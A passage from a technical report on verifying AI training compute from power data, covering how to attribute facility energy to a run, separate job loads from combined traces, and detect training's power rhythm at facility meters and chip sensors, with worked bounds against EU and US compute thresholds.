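In the earlier example, one run occupied a 40-megawatt cluster for 90 days, which corresponded to 9.3×10^25 FLOP. The table instead assumes that the cluster ran a whole development program, including data generation, in the same proportions as Olmo 3. It converts all the energy to compute at 3×10^11 FLOP per joule, which overstates the compute used for generation.

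| What counts as the run | Energy for Olmo 3 | Share of program | Compute on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the larger model | 1.42 GWh | 12% | 1.1×10^25 FLOP |
| All final stages of the larger Think model | 1.61 GWh | 13% | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Final runs of all four models | 1.95 GWh | 16% | 1.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Those final runs and the generated data | 3.98 GWh | 32% | 3.0×10^25 FLOP |
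| Everything, including experiments | 12.3 GWh | 100% | 9.3×10^25 FLOP |

The widest definition includes more than eight times as much compute as the narrowest. Every row is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But if a program on this cluster had divided its compute as Moshi's did, final training would have used less than 4 percent of the total, or under 3.7×10^24 FLOP, which is below that threshold.

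The figure for the whole program is a valid upper limit under any of these definitions, as long as no job that counts ran at another site. Job records can lower this limit by showing which energy went to experiments, and can raise the lower limit by identifying jobs that the rule includes. But two inspectors with the same readings and complete job records could still report 1.2×10^25 and 3.0×10^25 FLOP, because one left out generated data and the other included it. A more accurate meter would not resolve this difference, so the regulation or agreement has to define which jobs belong to the run.

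## Can one job's power be picked out of a combined trace?

An inspector who has a rule for deciding which jobs belong to a run still has to find out how much energy those jobs used. Some sites have no submeter on the run's machines and no power readings for each server, leaving only a trace of the combined load. Disaggregation means estimating the separate loads that make up such a trace. Engineers have used it on household appliances since the 1980s, and a team at the University of Massachusetts tested it on ordinary servers in 2023, but there is little evidence from AI clusters.

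### One equation with many unknowns

If n loads share a meter, its reading at any time t is their sum:

P(t) = p1(t) + p2(t) + ... + pn(t)

The aim is to recover each term on the right from the total on the left.

Knowing only that the jobs' power adds up to the combined trace isn't enough to determine one job's power. Suppose jobs A and B share a meter that reads 5, 8 and 3 megawatts at three successive times. A could have drawn all the power each time, or A could have drawn 2, 4 and 1 megawatts while B drew 3, 4 and 2. The three readings give three equations with six unknowns. Each further reading adds one equation and two unknowns, so a longer trace doesn't help by itself.

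Knowing something about the individual loads helps separate them. Suppose A is always either off or drawing 3 megawatts, and B is either off or drawing 5. If the combined trace reads 5, then 8, then 3 megawatts, B must have run alone, then both, then A alone. Adding a job C that draws 8 megawatts would make the middle reading ambiguous, because it could come from C alone or from A and B together. Twenty such on/off loads have more than a million combinations, many with nearly the same total.

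A trace is more ambiguous when it includes more devices, devices with several power levels, or devices that the analyst doesn't know about, according to *Complexity of Power Draws for Load Disaggregation* (2015). The paper also cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of loads grows. Data centers usually keep a list of the jobs running at each moment, which rules out most of the possible combinations of loads.

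### Appliances in a house

George Hart, working at MIT and Columbia University, wanted to tell electric utilities how much energy each appliance in a home used without wiring a sensor to every one. Hart's *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989) describes a device that fits between the electricity meter and its socket and detects sudden changes in the home's total power draw. A refrigerator that draws 250 watts raises the total by that amount when its motor starts and lowers it by the same amount when the motor stops. Multiplying 250 watts by the time the motor ran gives the energy it used.

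Hart's device also measured reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and a motor without doing work. It could therefore distinguish a motor from a heater of the same wattage. In tests in three homes, the prototype reported 75 to 90 percent of the on/off events of the appliances it had identified.

Hart's overview *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* explains that dimmers and variable-speed tools are difficult to follow because their power doesn't change in steps. The method also couldn't track small appliances or those that are never switched off. *WattScope* (Guan, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) summarizes later research on buildings, which found that large loads such as electric dryers are easier to separate than small ones, that loads with regular cycles or a few fixed levels are easier than erratic ones, and that accuracy falls in bigger buildings with more loads.

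Loads proved harder to tell apart in offices and factories than in homes. *Non Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring in Commercial Buildings*, an early MIT paper, notes that step matching relies on loads that draw constant power while they are on, which variable-speed motors do not. *Instrumentation for High Performance Nonintrusive Electrical Load Monitoring*, also from MIT, adds that the method struggles where loads switch often or where engineers have evened them out and corrected their reactive power. Server power supplies usually include that correction, so reactive power would be little help in a data center.

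### Matching steps to the job log

In a data center, an inspector can look up when each job started instead of guessing from the size of a step in the power trace. Suppose a meter on the IT equipment of the 100-megawatt example facility records average power every five minutes. The run's machines draw 40 megawatts when working and 10 megawatts when idle. All other IT loads draw 43 megawatts. According to the job log, the run started at noon on 1 March and stopped at noon on 11 March, 240 hours later.

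The meter reads 53 megawatts just before the job starts and 83 megawatts just after, an increase of 30 megawatts. Over 240 hours, a 30-megawatt load uses 7.2 GWh.

This figure includes only dynamic energy, because the machines' idle power was already in the reading before the run started. Converting it at the whole-server efficiency of 3×10^11 FLOP per joule would give 7.8×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Adding the 10 megawatts of idle power raises the energy to 9.6 GWh and the compute to 1.04×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the machines had been switched off before the run, the step would have been the full 40 megawatts, so the inspector needs to know whether they were idle or off.

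The table shows how other events on the site could change the result.

| What happens at the site | Estimated dynamic power | Estimated energy over 240 hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run starts | 30 MW | 7.2 GWh | None |
| Other jobs drawing 6 MW start in the same interval | 36 MW | 8.6 GWh | +20% |
| Other jobs drawing 6 MW stop in the same interval | 24 MW | 5.8 GWh | −20% |
| The other loads later average 5 MW more than before the start, and the inspector subtracts a fixed base | 35 MW | 8.4 GWh | +17% |
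| The run takes over from an equally demanding job on the same machines | 0 MW | 0 GWh | −100% |

On a busy site, other jobs often start or stop at about the same time as the run. If 12 other jobs start or stop every hour at random times, the chance that at least one does so in the same five-minute interval as the run's start is 63 percent. With a reading every ten seconds, the chance would be 3 percent. In practice, faster readings help less because a large run doesn't start all at once. Restarting a job on about 100,000 chips took Meta's engineers up to 10 minutes, so the rise in power may come well after the logged start time and be spread over several readings.

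An inspector who mistook another job for part of a training run would also repeat the error in the energy estimate for every hour that job ran. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes records from an MIT cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 chips, where jobs longer than a day made up 70 percent of the chip time. Each job shifted the cluster's load for as long as it ran.

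The drift in the fourth row of results comes mainly from customers' queries. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the electrical demands of AI sites, inference load follows daily and weekly patterns. If a run started at night, when demand was low, a base measured just before the start would be too low for most of the following days. The inspector can avoid this by using only the readings just before and after each start and stop, but must then assume that the run's power stayed constant in between.

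Power can also drop sharply in the middle of a job. Li and Li (2025), in *AI Load Dynamics*, measured the current of a desktop NVIDIA RTX 4090 chip as it trained a small language model. When the software saved a checkpoint, the current fell from near its peak to almost idle within milliseconds. An inspector who has the trace but no log could mistake such a drop for the end of the job. Five-minute averages hide brief drops, though the drops still lower the average power slightly.

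More starts and stops make the method more accurate. Two jobs that start together often finish at different times. If the 6 megawatts of other jobs in the second row end two days later, the meter drops by 6 megawatts and the inspector can correct the starting step from 36 to 30. The run's own failures also help because each stall and restart adds two steps. The ByteDance run with 28 segments in ten days would have provided up to 56 steps. If random coincidences typically shifted each step by 6 megawatts, averaging all 56 would reduce the error to about 0.8 megawatts.

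Averaging doesn't remove errors that repeat. If the scheduler always gives the run's machines to other jobs when the run stops, every step will be too small. A run that continues for months without stopping produces too few steps, and between steps it looks like part of the base load, as do Hart's appliances that nobody switches off. Batteries could also hide the steps. Hart warned that randomly charging and discharging a storage device would make his monitor almost useless, although the masking itself would be detectable.

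### WattScope

The most thorough test of disaggregation on data-center servers is a 2023 study by Guan and colleagues, which covers ordinary servers without AI chips, each shared by several jobs. Their system, WattScope, uses readings from meters outside the servers, so it needs no access to the software on them.

WattScope uses a library of neural networks, each trained on one type of job. Job types are defined by how much their power varies, how regularly the pattern repeats and how high the average is. The cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, lists the jobs on each server and their types. WattScope uses this list to pick the closest model. The model takes the last 100 readings of the server's total power, a little over eight hours at one reading every five minutes, and estimates how much of the current reading belongs to one job. WattScope also adds up the estimates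 for all jobs and switches models if the sum drifts too far from the measured total.

To test this, the team needed each job's true power, which the available records did not include. Microsoft's Azure trace covers about 2.7 million rented virtual machines over 30 days, and Google's covers about 2.5 million jobs over 31 days. Both list processor and memory use every five minutes. Guan and colleagues recreated 10,000 samples from each trace on a single metered server, recorded the power it drew, and used the results to convert the rest of the records into watts. In most of the tests, a job's "true" power is therefore an estimate from its processor and memory use. The team notes that its results measure only the error from disaggregation, not any error in this conversion.

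They measured the error as the average gap between the estimated and reference power, divided by the job's average power:

error = sum of |estimated power − reference power| ÷ sum of reference power

Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over time, so the error in a job's total energy is at most this figure and often smaller.

| Test | Source of the reference power | Average error |
|---|---|---|
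| Five Azure jobs on one server | Processor and memory records | 22% |
| One job among about 40 others, on each of 1,100 Google servers | Processor and memory records | 9% |
| Jobs from 30 Google servers, replayed on real machines for three weeks | A meter, with each job run alone | 7% |

In the Google test, the error was 10 percent or less for 69 percent of the jobs, above 20 percent for about 8 percent, and 90 percent for the worst job. The replay on real machines is the only test with measured power for each job, and even its jobs were artificial, because they were run by a program that imitates recorded processor and memory loads.

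In the five-job test, much of the accuracy came from knowing a job's usual power. Always guessing each job's average gave an error of 33 percent, not far above WattScope's 22 percent. A method closer to Hart's had an error of 105 percent. It assumes each job has a few fixed power levels and searches for the combination nearest to the total, but server jobs rarely keep to a few levels.

Steady jobs were the easiest to separate, and most jobs were fairly steady. In a sample of 10,000 Azure jobs, about three quarters had a standard deviation below 60 percent of their average power, and 91 percent had some repeating pattern. Adding more jobs to a server reduced the error because the fluctuations of many small jobs average out. This is the opposite of the finding for houses. If the same holds for a whole building, a large training run would be easier to separate from thousands of small jobs than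 from one other large run.

There are several reasons not to apply the 9 percent to an AI site. Most of the tests used models already trained on power data from the job they were meant to separate, and more data helped little beyond about 1,500 readings, or roughly five days' worth. An inspector would have no such history for a new run unless someone had metered it separately, which would reduce the need for disaggregation. Guan and colleagues also tested models on similar jobs on other servers. Accuracy held up well for jobs whose power varied little or moderately but fell as variability increased.

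WattScope also assumes that each job has reserved resources, so its power depends on its own behavior. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) instead models a system in which inference has priority and batch jobs use whatever chips are left. A batch job's power then falls when customers' demand for inference rises, and a model trained on the job's usual pattern would misestimate its power.

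WattScope's models divide a server's idle power among its jobs in proportion to their use of the machine, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge is a policy choice. A disaggregated figure can therefore depend on an allocation rule, and an inspector who used it would face the same mismatch between energy and efficiency as with Google's accounts.

### Tests on AI chips

In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025), Vamja, Ray and colleagues at IBM tried to separate the power used by jobs running on different partitions of a single AI chip, an NVIDIA A100. The chip reports each partition's activity but not its power, so the team trained models to predict power from activity and applied them to each partition separately.

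In one experiment, two language models answered queries on neighboring partitions. The sum of the two power estimates differed from the measured total by about 40 percent on average. Even when both partitions were idle, the estimate was about 70 watts too high. Vamja and colleagues then rescaled the estimates to fit the total:

partition's dynamic power = (its estimate ÷ sum of all estimates) × measured dynamic power of the chip

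Rescaling makes the sum right, but it doesn't show whether each partition got the right share. If one estimate is 50 percent too high and the other is correct, both rescaled figures will be wrong. The team had no measurement of each partition's true power, so it changed the load on one partition and checked whether the other's estimate stayed the same. With the general models, one partition's share rose when a neighbor started work. Models trained on the activity of each partition in the current mix of jobs gave steadier results.

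The same experiments showed that a chip running several jobs doesn't always draw the sum of what each job would draw alone. When the team ran 32-bit and 64-bit calculations at the same time, the chip drew much less than the combined power of running them separately. There is then no single correct way to divide the power between the jobs, and the operator must again choose a rule such as the Shapley value. This matters less for a large training run, which normally has whole servers to itself.

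Other recent research estimates power from job records without trying to separate a trace. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) uses this formula for the energy of a group of chips:

E = T × w × [φ + (1 − φ) × q(u)]

T is the chip's rated power, w is the number of chip-hours, φ is the fraction of rated power that an idle chip draws, and q(u) is a curve that rises with the chip's reported utilization. For training jobs, the basic version of the curve can overshoot the measured average by 15 to 45 percent. An inspector could use such an estimate to set an upper limit on the run's energy, but a lower limit based on it might exceed the real energy.

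Meter readings can correct estimates of this kind. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) combines second-by-second readings from the chips with 20-second and one-minute readings from rack meters to model the whole rack's power, including ordinary processors, network equipment and storage. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides measured profiles of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100s, which could serve as a library for a system like WattScope. The chips' built-in power sensors have an error of about ±5 percent, and any model trained on their readings inherits that error.

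The MIT records would allow a more direct test. They contain ten readings a second for every chip assigned to a job, and each job's start and end times. A researcher could add the jobs into one trace, hide the individual readings, try to recover them and compare the results with the measurements. The forecasting study adds the jobs together but predicts the cluster's total power. Its records don't cover chips without a job, so it assumes 40 watts for each, or about 18 kilowatts when no jobs are running.

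### Naming a job and measuring its energy

Several recent systems can identify the kind of work a chip is doing from its power draw. This differs from disaggregation because the systems output a label rather than an amount of energy.

In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classified 18 programs, including language models, image generators and scientific simulations, by their power draw. They measured the power of AMD MI300X chips every one or two milliseconds and kept only the readings at or above half the chip's rated power. For each program, they calculated the fraction of these readings in each of several power ranges, then grouped programs with similar distributions.

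Each trace contained only one program, so Minos never had to separate a mixture. Its groups also don't match the purposes that matter to an inspector. The group with the most frequent high peaks included an image generator and some language-model inference, but also LAMMPS, which simulates molecules. The same language model could land in different groups depending on how many queries it handled at once. Because the method uses fractions of readings, an hour of work and a month of the same work look alike, although the month uses about 700 times as much energy.

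Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested something closer to what an inspector needs to know: whether a GPU is running training, inference or non-AI work. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told the three categories apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. But the probe detects only changes in current, and the classifier ignores the size of the signal, so the method can identify a training job but does not estimate its energy.

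*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a whole site's total power as a sum of runs and detects the repeating cycle of training in simulated traces.

Labels can still help an inspector choose the right model from a library or check that a job logged as training behaved like one. They also show whether to use the efficiency figure for training or the one for generating text. But to find the run's energy, the inspector still needs the size of its load and how long it lasted.

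### Carrying the error into the limits

A successful separation raises the lower limit on a run's compute and lowers the upper one, but how far they move depends on its error. If an estimate can differ from the true energy by a fraction e of the true value, the limits are:

lower limit = estimate ÷ (1 + e)

upper limit = estimate ÷ (1 − e), or the whole meter's IT energy if that is less

Suppose a separation gives 40 megawatts, including idle power, for the example run over the full 90 days. That again comes to 86.4 GWh and 9.3×10^25 FLOP. Without the separation, the run's compute could be anywhere from zero to 1.9×10^26 FLOP. The table applies errors of the sizes that Guan and colleagues and Vamja and colleagues found in their tests. These errors are only illustrative, because neither team studied a site like this.

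| Largest error allowed for | Energy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79–96 GWh | 8.5×10^25 to 1.04×10^26 FLOP |
| 20% | 72–108 GWh | 7.8×10^25 to 1.17×10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 62–144 GWh | 6.7×10^25 to 1.56×10^26 FLOP |
| 90% | 45–180 GWh | 4.9×10^25 to 1.9×10^26 FLOP |

The average error is too small a margin for setting limits on a job's power, because many jobs' errors will exceed it. In WattScope's Google results, a 10 percent margin would have given false limits for up to 31 percent of the jobs, and a 20 percent margin for up to 8 percent. With a 90 percent margin, the separation no longer lowers the upper limit, but it still raises the lower limit well above zero.

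The lower limits also depend on the 40 megawatts being labeled correctly. If that load turned out to be inference, the lower limit on the run would return to zero, however accurate the measurement. The upper limits hold only if the other 43 megawatts include none of the run's jobs. Errors in estimating those other loads also add up when an inspector subtracts them.

If the label is right, all four lower limits are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so even a poor separation would show that the run had passed it. The American threshold of 10^26 lies inside all four ranges. To show that the run had stayed below it, an inspector would need a separation with an error of less than about 7 percent.

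## Can a facility meter tell training from inference?

The lower limits in the last example hold only if the 40-megawatt load was training. A site's power trace can help an inspector check this, because a large training run makes power rise and fall in a regular rhythm and inference mostly does not. But to show the rhythm, a meter has to take readings much more often than operators' billing meters do.

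### The rhythm of a training run

In each step of a synchronous training run, the chips calculate how the weights should change and then exchange results. They draw a lot of power during the calculation and less during the exchange, when they spend much of the time waiting. All the chips switch phases at nearly the same moment, so the swings in their power draw add together instead of averaging out.

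Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used published measurements of chips and clusters to build a statistical model of this cycle and study how data centers might disturb the grid. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second (hertz, or Hz). Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. A run that drew 40 megawatts while calculating would therefore fall to about 28 megawatts during each exchange, about once a second.

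Other sources give a wider range. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents equipment for smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings that repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. Some of the largest runs may swing more slowly, since a normal step took about 20 seconds in Meta's tests with up to 100,000 chips.

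Measurements on real servers support the idea that the chips' power draw rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* recorded the power of H100 servers while they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model. The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. If each server had fluctuated independently, it would have grown only with the square root of that number. Part of the variation came from the roughly three minutes each job spent loading the model and data, so the result does not isolate the rhythm of training.

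### Why inference looks different

A single chip's power can change just as sharply during inference. When Li and Li sent requests to a language model on their desktop chip, the current rose from near idle to 20–25 amperes in under 200 milliseconds. It fell back within tens of milliseconds when the answer was complete.

The difference appears when many chips share a meter. Users send requests at different times, and the answers vary in length. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how each chip moves between reading a prompt at high power, generating text at lower power, and idling. At any moment, some chips are drawing more power while others are drawing less. Across 10,000 servers, independent fluctuations would add up to only about 100 times those of one server, whereas synchronized ones would reach 10,000 times.

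The same arithmetic applies to several training runs behind one meter. Four equal, unsynchronized runs would typically produce twice the swing of one run, but if synchronized they would produce four times as much. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines whether a shared power limit could synchronize separate jobs. If it could, an inspector who found one strong rhythm could not assume it came from a single run.

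The rhythm can be strong enough to detect on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of field evidence on how data centers behave on the grid, describes a year-long record that the utility Dominion kept with fast grid instruments. Dominion found a load cycle of about 0.40 Hz. Engineers had first mistaken it for a grid stability problem, but the record showed that it came from the data centers' workloads.

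### A detector that follows the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a facility meter could detect training that the operator had declared as inference. In their simulated facility, one main workload accounts for 90 percent of peak power. Four smaller training runs share 5 percent, and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 5 percent. The main workload is a training run in half of the five-minute traces and inference in the other half. The eight small jobs run in all of the traces.

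The simulated rhythm drifts, as it would in a real run. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day also shift training speed by 1 or 2 percent. A test that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore miss a real run.

The team's detector follows the frequency as it moves, with a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers later used to search for gravitational waves:

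1. Subtract the trace's average power and cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds, and a new one starts every 8 seconds.
2. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each strength by the frame's median and take the logarithm. A general increase in activity then has no effect, but a single strong rhythm stands out.
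4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that together they form the path with the highest score. Each move to a neighboring frequency costs one point, which favors slow drift over random jumps.
5. Report training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1 percent of the inference traces exceed.

The score is:

score = (sum of the logarithms along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

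Every trace has a best path, even a trace that contains only noise. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, because its path only connected random peaks.

The detector caught at least 96 percent of the training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It caught all of them when the rhythm typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent at a drift of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent with no drift, but only 59 percent at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 percent at 0.4 Hz.

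At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an inspector who treated each of a day's 288 five-minute windows separately would get about three false alarms a day from a site that ran only inference and small jobs. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive windows. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

Telling training from inference in a shared building is easier when the main workload draws 90 percent of peak power. In the 100-megawatt example facility, the training run draws only 40 of the 83 megawatts of IT power, or about half. Kimpson and colleagues ran a separate test closer to this case, with a training run making up half the load and unrelated work the rest. Three classifiers, two of which included the path score among their inputs, flagged the training in every trace.

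### The meter it needs

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. Detection falls sharply outside these limits:

| Meter setting | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
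| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |

One reading a second is too slow to detect a power cycle of about one second, because each reading falls at roughly the same point in the cycle. Averaging over a full second also hides the cycle, because the high and low phases cancel out. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before sampling. A meter with that filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

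Most existing records are sampled far too slowly to show a training run's power cycle. Google's samples of machine power are five minutes apart, and the rack meters in the earlier studies took readings every 20 seconds or every minute. A five-minute average covers about 300 cycles, which would shrink the example run's 12-megawatt swing by a factor of roughly a thousand, and an hourly record would shrink it further. An inspector therefore can't find the cycle in old billing data and needs a fast meter in place during the run.

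Readings once a second can still show slower patterns. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, used the one-second power readings that grid operators already collect at substations. They looked for episodes of 10 to 30 seconds in which several sites' power moved together, and measured this with an index:

index = variation explained by the strongest shared pattern ÷ total variation

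For three sites, the index is one third if they vary independently and equally, and 1 if they move in perfect step. The calculation also shows how much each site contributes to the shared pattern. This could help an inspector find the other buildings in a multi-site run, which no single meter can do. So far, Chaudhary and colleagues have tested the method only on a simulated grid with three AI data centers.

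### Other loads with the same rhythm

The main weakness of the facility-level results is that every trace came from a simulation. The training part relies on a model by Ko and Zhu, who had no measurements from the newest data centers because none were public. The inference part has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how inference software schedules requests and have not checked it against measured power. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, which makes the test harder, but gave it no steady rhythm. If real inference sometimes has one, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1 percent.

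Some kinds of inference probably produce a repeating power pattern like that of training. A company may run a model over a large batch of stored documents, or dedicate a group of servers to reading prompts. Under constant demand, these servers may repeat the same cycle of calculation and data transfer. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference with regularly timed requests, all three classifiers labeled every trace as training. The classifiers did the same for a non-AI program with a similar cycle.

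Hardware can also make power draw oscillate. Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100 chip, caused by the chip's own power management. That range includes the 0.40 Hz that Dominion recorded, so frequency alone can't identify training. The effect should matter less in a large cluster, since there is no obvious reason for thousands of separate control loops to stay synchronized. But building equipment can also cause large oscillations. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe one at about 14.7 Hz that came from a data center's backup power units and lasted around two hours. It was too fast to cause a false positive in this detector, but slower control loops might cause one.

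An inspector could reduce false alarms by listing the periodic signals that a site's equipment produces when no training is running, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. This would require access to the site and time to study its hardware.

The detector could also miss ordinary training. A run with 20-second steps has a frequency of 0.05 Hz, well below the lowest frequency the detector searches, and one of the detector's 16-second frames would not contain a full step. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Frames that held ten such steps would last more than three minutes, so the detector would also need traces much longer than five minutes.

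In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers for the model to learn from. This is essentially the same work as inference, so their power draw would probably look like inference too. The meter might then show a training pattern only from the chips that update the weights, or from neither group.

### Equipment that smooths the load

Operators have reason to remove the rhythm, because rapid swings can strain their own equipment and the grid. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the US utility Southern Company limits large customers' swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The example run's swing, at 12 megawatts, is slightly above 10 megawatts. A one-gigawatt run with the same 30 percent drop would swing by 300 megawatts, and its operator would have to remove almost all of that to meet this limit.

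Operators can smooth the load with hardware or software. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, describes supercapacitors inside servers that absorb power changes lasting less than a second, and NVIDIA firmware that raises power gradually when a job starts and can keep chips drawing power as it ends. Meta has used software smoothing on a training cluster that filled a whole data-center region. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that this smoothing completely removed the power pulses from training.

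Smoothing the load is a serious obstacle to detection at the facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that storage large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase the signal, though they did not simulate it. They did simulate a power system that suppressed a narrow range of frequencies. When it removed at least 90 percent of the swing near the center of that range, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent.

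If batteries or capacitors do the smoothing, the inspector can put a meter between the storage and the machines, where power draw still rises and falls with the training steps. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with those steps. If the storage is inside the racks, either meter may have to go there too. If the chips keep power steady by doing extra work, no meter placement will recover the pattern.

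Software smoothing also affects the conversion from energy to compute. If calculation takes about two thirds of each cycle and power drops by 30 percent for the rest, filling every dip with dummy work raises the run's energy by about 11 percent without adding useful compute.

### Sensors at the chip

Sensors on individual chips avoid some of these problems because they measure power before it mixes with other loads. Three studies from 2026 tested them:

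| Study | Sensor | Hardware | Main result | What a detection means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | The chip is training |
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | The chip's own counters, one reading a second | Nine NVIDIA models | 98.2% accuracy | The chip is training |
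| Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | The chip is doing undeclared work |

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the most recognizable part of training was the update at the end of each step, when the chip changes the model's weights. The update depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory, so it draws less power than the calculations before it. Inference has no such update. Their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, which suggests that a much slower and cheaper instrument might be enough.

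Rahman and Tajdari trained classifiers on nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data-transfer speed, so they needed no probe. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 programs on chips ranging from a laptop model to the B200, a data-center chip. The classifiers were nearly as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Those trained on one model of data-center chip were more than 90 percent accurate on other data-center models, but those trained on consumer chips often did much worse.

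The chip's readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspector can rely on them only if the hardware prevents tampering. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

Small error rates also matter more when there are many chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabeled about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, if the example facility had 44,000 chips serving customers, about 1,300 of them would be labeled as training. Chips doing the same job produce similar readings, so the classifier could also mislabel a whole job at once.

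In the November test, Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 during permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) instead of teaching a classifier what training looks like. A statistical model of these recordings then flagged any five-second window that looked different. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings in total. During one day of monitoring, the system caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson counted, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes.

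An alarm from this system means only that the chip's work did not match the declaration. The system was in alarm more than 99 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. An inspector trying to attribute energy would find this less useful than a "training" label, but it could help confirm that the other loads on a meter were what the operator declared.

The method's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the system was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. That mistake is easy to notice, but recordings that contain the wrong work can make the system miss training without raising any false alarms, so an inspector has to supervise the recording and check the system regularly with known training jobs. Recordings also need to cover several days. In one check, the system used a reference from a single session and flagged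 29 percent of the same kind of text generation on other days.

Nobody can yet say how well this would work in a data center. The test used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and the monitored day included less than half an hour of declared text generation. The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 86,000 chips would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting.

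Deliberate disguise can lower detection rates, both at the chip and at the facility meter, but it may also make training less efficient.

### From detection to a lower limit

A detector at the facility meter can indicate that training-like work took place and how long it lasted. If it flagged nearly every five-minute window for ten days, the inspector would have evidence of about 240 hours of training. The inspector could compare that figure with the operator's job log, or use it to support labeling a load separated from the trace as training.

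To calculate energy from the duration, the inspector also needs the run's power. The detector does not measure power, because its third step removes the size of the signal. A 5-megawatt run and a 40-megawatt run with equally clear rhythms could get the same score, though the larger run uses eight times as much energy in the same time. The inspector has to get the power from a separate measurement, such as a submeter or the steps in the trace when the run starts and stops. The power supplies in server racks can also report their consumption, but Ardestani and colleagues found that these readings were consistently too high. Meta corrects them with sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks.

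The height of the swing gives a rougher estimate:

power during calculation = height of the swing ÷ fraction by which power drops

A 12-megawatt swing implies that a run draws 40 megawatts while calculating if its power then drops by 30 percent, but only about 13 megawatts if it drops by 95 percent. Power cannot drop by more than 100 percent, so the run must draw at least 12 megawatts while calculating. If calculation takes at least 55 percent of each cycle, the average is at least 6.6 megawatts. Over 90 days, that is 14 GWh, or 1.5×10^25 FLOP at the assumed efficiency. This is a sixth of the 9.3×10^25 FLOP for a steady 40 megawatts, but it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

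Such an estimate, which Kimpson and colleagues did not test, assumes that one run caused the whole swing and that no other equipment amplified it. The inspector would also need a cautious efficiency figure to get a firm lower limit on operations, because the energy per operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026).

A trace with no detectable rhythm does not lower the upper limit. The site might have run only inference, but it might also have trained a model with long steps or used equipment that smooths the power draw.

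## What remains uncertain after the declared loads are subtracted?

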